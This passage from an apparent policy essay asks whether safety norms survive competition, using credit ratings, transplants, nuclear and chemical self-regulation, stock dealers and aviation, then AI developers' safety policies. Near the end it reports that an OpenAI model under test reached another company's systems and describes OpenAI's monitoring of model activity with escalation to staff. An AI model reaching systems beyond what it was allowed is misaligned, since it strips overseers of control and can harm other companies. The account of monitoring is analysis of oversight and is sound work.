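A different kind of competitor, the rating agency Egan-Jones, seems to have made S&P more careful. Egan-Jones charges investors, who lose money when a rating is too generous. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...*, Xia (2014) compared S&P's ratings of the same companies before and after Egan-Jones began to cover them. According to a CFA Institute summary (2014), the sample included 588 companies between 1999 and 2011, and S&P's ratings became three times more responsive to changes in credit risk. S&P seems to have reacted only when Egan-Jones gave a company a lower rating than S&P had, which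 fits Xia's explanation that Egan-Jones made S&P worry more about its reputation. But Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, and it may have picked ones that investors were already watching closely.

Investor-paid ratings are not necessarily better. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies that charge the companies they rate. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. Both studies can be right, because even a less accurate competitor can make S&P more careful by issuing a lower rating that might turn out to be correct.

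*The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) models why agencies paid by investors don't take over the market, even if investors benefit from strict ratings. Part of the reason is that investors who don't buy the ratings can still benefit from other investors' purchases. A norm of accurate rating is therefore hard to sustain by charging investors for it.

### Liver transplants and intensive care

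Transplant centres in the same area of the United States share the local supply of donated livers. Until March 2002, patients in intensive care had priority over all others, regardless of how sick each patient was. A centre could therefore help its patients by admitting them to intensive care early. Newspapers reported that some patients the University of Illinois listed as in intensive care spent weekends at home, and that one was having dinner in a restaurant when a liver became available. The university's programme later paid $2 million over the abuse.

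On 1 March 2002 the national organ network stopped counting intensive care and began to rank patients by a score based on blood tests. The number of competing centres stayed the same, but exaggeration no longer helped anyone. Snyder (2010), in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, compared about 5,200 transplants in the year before the change with about 5,400 in the year after it:

| | Transplant patients in intensive care, before | After |
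|---|---|---|
| Areas with one centre | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Areas with several centres | 26.8% | 14.1% |

The share fell by 9.2 percentage points more where centres competed. Patients were slightly sicker on average at transplant, so the fall did not reflect better health. Before the change, intensive-care patients were less sick in areas with several centres than in areas with one, but this difference disappeared afterwards.

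These hospitals were non-profits, their doctors had a professional code, and patients' lives were at stake. None of this prevented the exaggeration, perhaps because doctors also have a duty to their own patients. If rival centres exaggerated, an honest centre's patients would have waited longer. Snyder found no sign that livers had gone to the wrong people, apparently because each centre moved its own sickest patients forward and the exaggerations cancelled out. The main harm was unnecessary intensive care.

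Snyder warns that the study does not prove that competition caused the exaggeration, because centres were not distributed across the country at random. Areas with several centres are often big cities, which differ from other places in many ways. The study provides stronger evidence about the remedy. Intensive-care use fell sharply when the rules began to rely on something centres could not easily manipulate, even though they still competed for the same livers.

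### Nuclear plants that had to earn their living

For decades, utilities owned every American nuclear power reactor, and regulators set prices that covered the utilities' costs. When many states opened their electricity markets in the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities sold about half of the reactors to independent companies, which had to sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. In a study for the federal nuclear regulator, Bier, Joosten and colleagues wrote that the restructuring could affect safety.

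*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared reactors that utilities sold with those they kept. Safety improved at the sold reactors. In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman reports that they had fewer fires, unplanned power changes and serious enforcement actions, and that workers received less radiation. The sizes of these improvements are uncertain because such events are rare. The sold reactors also produced more electricity, about 10 percentage points more of their capacity according to Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, so the new owners did not make them safer by running them less.

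An unsafe reactor is expensive for its owner. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour takes in $960,000 a day, and most of its costs continue when it shuts down. If skipping a repair saves $1 million but adds a 5 percent chance of a 60-day shutdown, the owner loses nearly $2.9 million in expected sales. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less reason to avoid shutdowns, so market prices made owners keener to prevent the faults that cause them.

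Hausman points out that this depends on a regulator willing to close an unsafe plant. Otherwise an owner could keep a faulty reactor running and collect the $960,000. Federal inspectors and the industry's own inspection body visited both groups of plants throughout. The sales also transferred many reactors to companies that specialised in running them, so better management may explain some of the improvement.

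Nobody can measure how the sales affected the chance of a meltdown. Hausman has to assume that plants with fewer small incidents are also less likely to have a catastrophic one. That is plausible when the same faults cause both, but an owner might maintain the equipment that often causes shutdowns and neglect a safety system it expects never to use. The owner of a plant close to retirement also has little future income from it to protect, so might skip repairs that a younger plant would get.

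### Airlines after 1978

In 1978 Congress began to end federal control of airline fares and routes. New airlines entered, fares fell and several old carriers eventually went bankrupt. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept its power over safety, and the accident rate of the large airlines continued its long decline. This is weaker evidence than the nuclear study because deregulation reached the whole country at once. Better aircraft and air traffic control were making flying safer anyway, which could have hidden some harm that competition caused.

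Nancy Rose (1990) looked for that harm by comparing 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. She found that less profitable airlines had more accidents and incidents, especially among the smaller carriers. She used earlier profits to explain later accidents, so the accidents could not have caused the low profits, but bad management could have caused both. If the link is causal, financial slack helps pay for safety, and the industry's average safety record can improve while its financially weakest airlines become more dangerous.

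Accidents do hurt airlines financially, though perhaps not very much. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman (1988) found that a serious crash lowered the value of an airline's shares by about 1 percent on average. They found little sign that passengers avoided the airline afterwards, at least before deregulation. The regulator can impose a much larger loss. In May 1996, a plane flown by ValuJet, a fast-growing discount airline, crashed and killed all 110 people aboard. The FAA grounded the whole airline the next month, and ValuJet later merged with another carrier and dropped its name.

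### Competition and discrimination

Competition can also erode bad norms. In 1957 the economist Gary Becker argued that prejudice costs an employer money. Suppose a man and a woman would each produce 100 for a firm, but other employers' prejudice has pushed her wage down to 80 while his is 95. An employer who insists on hiring the man makes 15 less profit. A less prejudiced rival can hire the woman and charge lower prices, so the first employer can keep discriminating only if he has enough spare profit to cover the loss.

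Ross Levine, Alexey Levkov and Yona Rubinstein (2008) tested this argument using changes in banking law. Between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, American states removed limits on where banks could operate, and they did so in different years. Better access to loans helped start new firms that competed with established ones for customers and workers. The wage gap between Black and white workers shrank, even after accounting for education and experience. In states with more racial prejudice, about a quarter of this unexplained gap disappeared within five years. But easier credit may have helped Black workers in other ways, for example by increasing demand for labour generally. Federal law had also banned job discrimination since 1964, so competition was not the only pressure on employers.

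While regulation shielded them from competition, banks themselves had apparently used some of their profits to favour men. Sandra Black and Philip Strahan (2001) found that after deregulation, men's wages in banking fell by about 12 percent and women's by only 3 percent.

None of this shows whether prejudiced employers changed their behaviour or went out of business. Andrea Weber and Christine Zulehner (2014) investigated this by following new Austrian firms. Firms that started with very few women for their industry closed about 18 months earlier than those with a typical share, and the ones that survived hired more women over time. Selection and adaptation therefore both occurred. However, a low share of women is only a rough sign of prejudice. A founder who recruits only from a small circle of friends might hire few women and also run the firm badly.

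Judith Hellerstein, David Neumark and Kenneth Troske (2002) found a much weaker penalty for discrimination in American manufacturing. Among plants with a lot of market power, those that employed more women were more profitable, which suggests that the others were giving up profit to hire men. Plants with little market power showed no such difference. These results support Becker, but over five years, firms that seemed to discriminate did not clearly grow more slowly, and other companies were not clearly more likely to buy them. The Austrian firms were new and had little money, whereas an established manufacturer with high profits could absorb the cost of discriminating for a long time.

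Competition doesn't remove discrimination that customers want. If white diners will pay more to eat in a restaurant that excludes Black people, exclusion is a norm that customers pay for, and a competitor that serves everyone may lose money.

Supporters of discrimination can turn to the law when customers will not pay enough for it. Jennifer Roback (1986) studied streetcars in southern American cities around 1900. Most companies had not segregated their passengers, and many resisted when white politicians demanded it. Separate cars cost money, and divided cars ran with empty seats on one side while passengers stood on the other. Conductors also had to enforce the rule, and Black passengers might stop riding. The company in Mobile, Alabama, at first refused to enforce a 1902 segregation ordinance. Black passengers boycotted segregated streetcars in more than 25 cities between 1900 and 1906,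 but the laws remained in force.

Roback's evidence is a set of city histories rather than a statistical comparison. Many of the companies had a local monopoly, so they resisted segregation because it reduced their profits, not because rivals would undercut them. The law made segregation last by removing the companies' choice. A rule that binds every company can protect a cruel norm from the market as effectively as a good one.

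### Customers, observers and the cost of a lapse

The effect of competition varied across these markets. Three things help explain why: what the paying customer wants, whether anyone can see a lapse, and how much a lapse costs the firm.

| Market | What the payer wants | Who can see a lapse | Cost of a lapse to the firm | Conduct under competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | A pass | State auditors, if they look | Small risk of losing its licence | Laxer |
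| Bond ratings, after Fitch grew | A high grade | Investors, often years later | Some reputation, much later | Laxer, but disputed |
| Bond ratings, after Egan-Jones entered | A high grade | Investors, when the two agencies disagree | Some reputation, sooner | Stricter |
| Liver transplants before 2002 | A liver | Few people outside the centre | Usually none | More exaggeration |
| Nuclear power | Cheap electricity | Regulator and industry inspectors | Lost sales during a shutdown | Safer, except that nobody can measure the risk of a meltdown |
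| Airlines | A cheap and safe flight | Regulator, and everyone after a crash | Lost aircraft, lower share price, possible grounding | No visible decline |

Customers' preferences matter most when customers gain from the lapse. A driver whose car pollutes heavily will look for a lax garage, so being strict loses a garage business. People who buy electricity seldom know which reactor it came from and reward neither safety nor danger, so a reactor's owner can be careful without driving customers away.

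How easily outsiders can check a firm's work seems to matter even when the customer stays the same. Companies still paid S&P after Egan-Jones arrived, but investors could now compare the two agencies' grades. Transplant centres still wanted livers after 2002, but blood tests left them much less room to exaggerate how sick their patients were. In New York, competition had almost no effect on results for cars whose emissions test was harder to manipulate. None of this required firms to become more ethical or markets to become less competitive.

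Competition can reduce both prejudice in hiring and carelessness at a reactor because both cost the firm money. An employer who turns away a good worker loses her output, and an owner who lets a reactor break down loses its sales. By contrast, a garage loses nothing when a polluting car goes back on the road.

This pattern comes from only a handful of markets, and it is easy to find a pattern after seeing the results. A fairer test would use it to predict what happens in a market that nobody has studied yet. The pattern also holds less well for the largest harms, because a company can lose no more than it owns. If an accident would do $100 billion of damage and the owner is worth $5 billion, the owner bears at most a twentieth of the cost. Competition may then make the owner very careful about ordinary breakdowns but leave it with far too little reason to prevent a disaster.

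## Comparing industries that policed their own safety

An accident at one company can also cost its competitors money. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio. Operators there caught the problem in time, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the Three Mile Island crew. The accident released little radiation, but it turned many Americans against nuclear power, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered expensive changes at every other plant.

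By the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and spread such lessons. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because the utilities believed that another accident anywhere could ruin them all. He thought this shared risk explained why they let INPO criticise them so harshly.

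The utilities also shared some of the financial risk directly. Reddy, in a blog post on insurance for AI, points out that after a major accident every reactor owner must help pay for damage that private insurance doesn't cover. The most an owner can owe is now above $150 million per reactor, but in 1979 it was only $5 million, so fear of new regulation and closures probably mattered more.

### Grades for nuclear plants

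INPO inspects each plant about every two years, using its own staff and experienced people on loan from other utilities. About 13,000 of these visiting experts had taken part over the years, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The inspectors report to the utility's chief executive in person, and INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The grades are confidential, but at a closed session each year the chief executives see all the plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

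A bad grade also costs a utility money, because grades affect premiums at the utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), according to slides published by the think tank CSIS. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) notes that NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO. According to the slides, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and senior executives responded by giving it more authority.

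### Peach Bottom

Confidential grades did not fix the problems at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant run by Philadelphia Electric. After an inspection in December 1984, INPO warned the company's chief executive about declining performance. A year later the plant received INPO's lowest grade. The grade rose by one step in late 1986, but on 31 March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent a history of the case to the company's board in January 1988, and the company's president, John Austin (1988), forwarded it to the NRC.

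INPO had criticised the supervision of these crews, but there is no sign in Pate's letter that INPO's inspectors knew about the sleeping. The NRC learned of it from engineers whom the company had hired from General Electric to make the operators more professional. The engineers had told the company's managers first, without success.

Even the shutdown did not persuade the chief executive. When INPO's inspectors listed the plant's problems again that October, he asked, in effect, why they were raising them when the company had just reorganised. INPO's Pate then sent his letter to every director and asked the company to pass copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the leaders of the NRC. Austin resigned within a month, according to the campaign group TMIA, and by April the company had a new chief executive. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million (Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a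 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*).

INPO recognised the bad management at Peach Bottom more than a year before the NRC acted, but could not correct it until the NRC had closed the plant. People who lived nearby had no way to learn that INPO had given the plant its lowest grade.

### How much INPO improved safety

American nuclear plants became much more reliable after 1979. In 1980 a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year, and by 2000 it went a whole year without an automatic shutdown. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because the NRC was tightening its own rules and every utility joined INPO at about the same time, which left no non-members for comparison.

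INPO's inspections also missed at least one serious danger. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. The NRC hadn't noticed either. It had wanted the plant to look for cracks by the end of 2001, but let it keep running for another six weeks. The NRC's inspector general later found that concern for the company's finances had influenced this decision.

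INPO also faced little competitive pressure at first. Most utilities in the 1980s still had a local monopoly and regulated prices, so spending more on safety did not lose them customers. INPO's early success is therefore weak evidence that peer inspection can keep competitors from undercutting one another. It did survive the later opening of electricity markets, and Hausman found that safety improved during that period at the reactors that utilities sold.

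### Responsible Care

Chemical companies competed much more than utilities did, and they too suffered for one another's accidents. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

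In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of six codes with more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership. The codes set no minimum level of performance. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association never expelled a company for falling short. Antitrust law limited the penalties the association could impose, as it had limited what engineers could demand of one another.

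King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They took the plants' legally required reports of toxic releases, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant's total with what its size and line of business would predict. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. Members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, a test that relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Neither test found that members improved faster.

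The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over those years. Lenox credited public pressure and more efficient production (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members did not, possibly because membership made dirty companies look like clean ones, so activists and regulators concentrated on non-members.

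Companies that find it hard to cut pollution may join the programme to get help, which would make the programme look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by using reasons for joining that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. In an example from an earlier draft of the paper, political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow Chemical to join, which would also put its Louisiana plant in the programme even though nothing had changed there.

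The study covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the increase equals nearly four years of lost progress. The lack of any benefit is more certain than the exact figure. The method assumes that what a company learns at one plant does not help its other plants, and the earlier draft, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per worker, found no clear effect on average.

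Responsible Care seems to have worked better against accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and stops production, while pollution mostly harms other people. Members may therefore have had good reason to follow the programme's advice on accidents and ignore its advice on waste, though neither study tests this.

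### Auditors for chemical plants

From 2005 the association required members to hire accredited outside auditors, who inspected the company's headquarters and a sample of its plants. Companies had to renew their certificates every three years. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

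The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress. They did not require any particular level of emissions, so a company could pass without polluting less. Government rules also covered more of the programme's original activities over time, from 13 percent in 1988 to 75 percent by 2002, according to a 2013 draft of the certification study. By 2002, a company that followed the original codes was mostly doing what the law already required of its competitors.

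King has since argued that effective schemes usually have an impartial check on compliance (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). The chemical industry's experience suggests that impartial auditors do little good unless they measure the harm itself.

### Stock dealers and the missing eighths

American stock dealers had a self-regulator with much stronger powers. In 1938 Congress allowed them to form associations that could write rules and punish members, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered as one in 1939. It could fine, suspend or expel a firm. From 1983 nearly every firm that traded shares with the public had to belong, so expulsion meant leaving the business.

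Dealers earn the spread, the gap between the price at which they buy a share and the higher price at which they sell it. In the early 1990s prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so the smallest normal spread was 12.5 cents. William Christie and Paul Schultz (1994) studied 100 of the most active shares on Nasdaq, a market the NASD owned. For 70 of them, dealers almost never quoted a price that ended in an odd number of eighths, which kept the spread at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought and resold 1,000 shares lost $250 to the spread instead of $125. Similar shares on other American exchanges showed no such pattern.

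Newspapers reported the finding in May 1994, and within days dealers had cut the spreads on several of the largest companies' shares by nearly half. An SEC investigation later found that when a dealer narrowed a spread, competitors had telephoned to complain and had sometimes refused to trade with that dealer. The NASD had evidence of the practice for years and did little about it, partly because large dealers had too much influence over its committees. The dealers had successfully enforced a norm of wide spreads on one another, which cost their customers money.

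In 1996 the NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement, and it separated its regulatory arm from the Nasdaq market. Dealers paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits. In 2007 the NASD merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), whose board now has more members from outside the industry than from inside it. One proposal for regulating AI uses FINRA as a model.

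Compulsory membership does not keep all offenders out. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) found that about half of financial advisers with a new misconduct record left their firms within a year, and that 44 percent of those who left found another job in the industry within a year.

### Near misses in the air

In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

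The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting system in 1975, but pilots did not want to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names, and the FAA waives the penalty for most accidental violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. NASA has since received more than two million reports.

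The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) attributes much of aviation's safety to keeping safety out of competition. This works for reporting safety problems because reporting costs airlines little, so an airline whose pilots stay silent gains hardly any advantage over one whose pilots report. The reporting system's survival for 50 years is therefore little evidence about whether costly norms can survive competition.

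Reports prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that records from roughly the previous three years already contained 15,214 cases of aeroplanes and helicopters coming close to each other near the airport, 85 of them very close.

### Comparisons written for AI policy

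In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw eight lessons for AI companies from voluntary safety schemes in aviation and nuclear power. They chose these industries partly because industry groups had been important to improving safety there. This risks survivorship bias, because failed schemes might have had the same features as the successful ones. Both industries also had a powerful safety regulator. Wolak and Taylor compare nuclear power with finance and warn that some mechanisms can't or shouldn't be transferred from one industry to another.

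Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, a project for the Center on Long-Term Risk, examined six of 20 possible cases. The two most successful were the physicist Leo Szilard's campaign in 1939–40 to keep nuclear research from Germany, and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for experiments with recombinant DNA. Self-governance seemed more likely when the danger was obvious, the field was small and the government looked ready to step in, although Szilard faced no such threat of intervention. Support from respected scientists and from gatekeepers such as journals also helped.

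Loke acknowledges the study's weaknesses, including subjective scores based on an hour or two of reading per case. The study is also about what gets self-governance started rather than what makes it last, and the scientists in its two best cases were not competing for customers. The closest case to a competitive market is the manufacture of synthetic DNA, where four companies had 80 percent of sales. Large drug companies pressed these suppliers to check orders for dangerous sequences, so a supplier that refused risked losing important customers. The suppliers agreed on standards, but the American government then published weaker guidance.

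If an industry waits for a disaster before starting a safety scheme, people are harmed first. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that drug companies did not have to prove their products safe before selling them until a medicine killed more than 100 Americans in 1937. Aviation was a partial exception. Industry leaders supported a federal safety law in 1926 because they thought flying could not become a big business without one.

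### What separated the schemes

| Scheme | Who checks | What they check | Strongest penalty | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | INPO staff and people from other utilities | How the plant runs | Higher premiums, exposure to the board and the NRC | Safer, but with no comparison group |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Mostly the company itself | Management practices | Expulsion, never used | No less pollution, probably fewer accidents |
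| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside auditors | Management systems | Loss of membership | No detectable further change |
| NASD in the early 1990s | NASD staff and committees of dealers | Compliance with its rules | Expulsion from the business | Dealers kept spreads wide |
| Aviation reporting | NASA | Pilots' and others' accounts of mistakes | None for most reports | More warnings, not always heeded |

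Shared exposure can't explain why INPO did better than Responsible Care, because both industries had it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that a shared reputation also tempts firms to free ride on their competitors' precautions. An industry can also protect its reputation through publicity, without becoming any safer. Shared exposure gives companies a reason to set up a scheme, but each company still has to decide whether to pay for compliance.

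Strong penalties were not enough either. The NASD could drive a firm out of business, but the members who influenced its decisions were profiting from the wide spreads. INPO's inspectors also came from the industry, but a careless plant threatened their own employers. They examined how plants actually ran. When a utility ignored them, INPO could go to the utility's board and insurer, and to the regulator, Rees's "gorilla in the closet", which had the power to close the plant.

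The oil industry copied only part of this design. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission recommended a safety institute like INPO, which the commission's co-chairman said would supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal 2010). The commission doubted that the American Petroleum Institute (API) could set reliable standards while also serving as the industry's main lobbyist (Safety+Health, *Government, industry unprepared for risks*). The API still set up a Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation in 2011.

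Copying INPO would also be harder where people disagree about what counts as safe. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that there is more disagreement about what an AI evaluation should measure than about standards for safe aircraft. INPO may also owe much of its success to supervising a few dozen utilities that had little to gain from undercutting one another, whereas Responsible Care's members faced more than a thousand competitors outside the programme.

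## What AI developers did with their safety commitments under competition

American utilities in the 1980s lost few customers by spending more on safety, but frontier AI developers have no such protection. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A developer can therefore lose much of its lead in a single pause to add safeguards. Several companies have nevertheless promised to accept this kind of loss. Most of these promises are less than four years old, so even those that have held have not been tested for long.

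### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before the required safeguards were ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still presented the policy as a public promise not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

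Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the policy, had helped develop the idea with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalls that one goal was to make developers work on safeguards more urgently. A company has a good reason to build safeguards quickly if it can't train its next model until they exist.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had a footnote from the start that allowed exceptions to its commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces how the footnote changed. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to reach a dangerous capability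 without equivalent safeguards. A single competitor could now undo the promise, as happened to the London drapers' agreement to close early when one shop stayed open.

Anthropic did keep the part of the policy that it had to apply. In May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, to prevent people from stealing its models or using them to make chemical and biological weapons. They include filters that check both what users ask and what the model answers. The safeguards remain in place, and Anthropic (2026) reported that it had implemented them alone and at reasonable cost. However, also in May 2025, just as it first had to meet the security standard, Anthropic narrowed it to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued, perhaps rightly, that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users.

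On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the promise to pause. Many of the stricter safeguards it had planned for future models became industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic itself would follow only under certain conditions. Anthropic said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth. It also doubted that any company could meet the toughest requirements alone, citing a RAND report which found that the highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

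The main argument, however, was about competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, warns that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. This goes further than the replacement argument because it implies that refraining does harm, not just that it achieves nothing.

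Armstrong's racing model gives some support to the argument against slowing down alone, because a careful team that drops out leaves the race to careless ones. In Gan's model, however, slowing down alone still helps a little. Nobody has shown which model is closer to the truth, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in favoring Armstrong's.

Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". In a clear case of adaptation, it gave up the promise because it expected rivals to undercut it, before any had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

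Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. The old policy had also given the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. But they worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also thought that if the problem was collective action, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

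Some critics say Anthropic broke a firm promise, and others say it let a weak promise look firm. The footnote supports the second charge, and Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic did not correct people who thought the promise was binding. Either way, Anthropic removed the promise without ever having paused under it, so the promise was never really tested.

### Pausing without a promise

In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In November it announced that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. If the nearest rival was three months behind, six weeks would use up half of Anthropic's lead. According to Johnson, the company had also held back some new models from general release because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough.

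The delay is hard to call a surviving norm because Anthropic started it after removing the written rule. This reverses a common pattern, in which a written code outlives the conduct it requires. Nothing in the policy required Anthropic to start the delay, and Anthropic alone decides in January whether it has made enough progress to end it. It could choose differently when a rival is closer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost and sometimes doesn't.

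Version 3.0 also introduced a public list of safety goals that Anthropic does not treat as binding. Anthropic met one of them in October 2026, almost three months early. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system that looks for ways around Anthropic's filters against biological weapons. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the outsiders to whom Anthropic had offered rewards for the same task. This shows that a company can meet a goal without binding itself to it. But Anthropic chose a goal it expected to be able to reach, and it judged the result itself.

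### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has had its own clause about competitors since April 2025. Under this clause, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make the clause narrower than Anthropic's second footnote, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

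The framework's hardest test came in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that a model under test had reached another company's systems. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

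OpenAI's framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced that, on the latest models it meant to release, it had paused for two weeks reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for successful behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of development over safety. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

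OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company changed its monitoring. Software now examines the internal activity of the most capable models as they work and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. When these detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI had not previously monitored all training runs in which models used tools.

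Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power OpenAI needs for the work being monitored. Monitoring may be a harder norm to keep than the two-week pause, because it uses extra computing power every day and the company will constantly be tempted to cut back. A competitor that skipped it could use that computing power for research.

OpenAI's pause left its competitors free to carry on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not follow, because it thought its own guardrails already prevented the behaviour that might call for one. OpenAI paused without waiting for its closest rival to do the same, even though its clause about competitors might have given it an excuse not to pause.

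How much OpenAI sacrificed is less clear. It wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it had not announced a release date for Astra, so outsiders can't tell how late the model was. It released Astra only 27 days after first warning that it might be dangerous. The pause also covered only part of the company's work. Delaying its biggest planned training run may have been a larger sacrifice. That run was still on hold on 18 August while OpenAI tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

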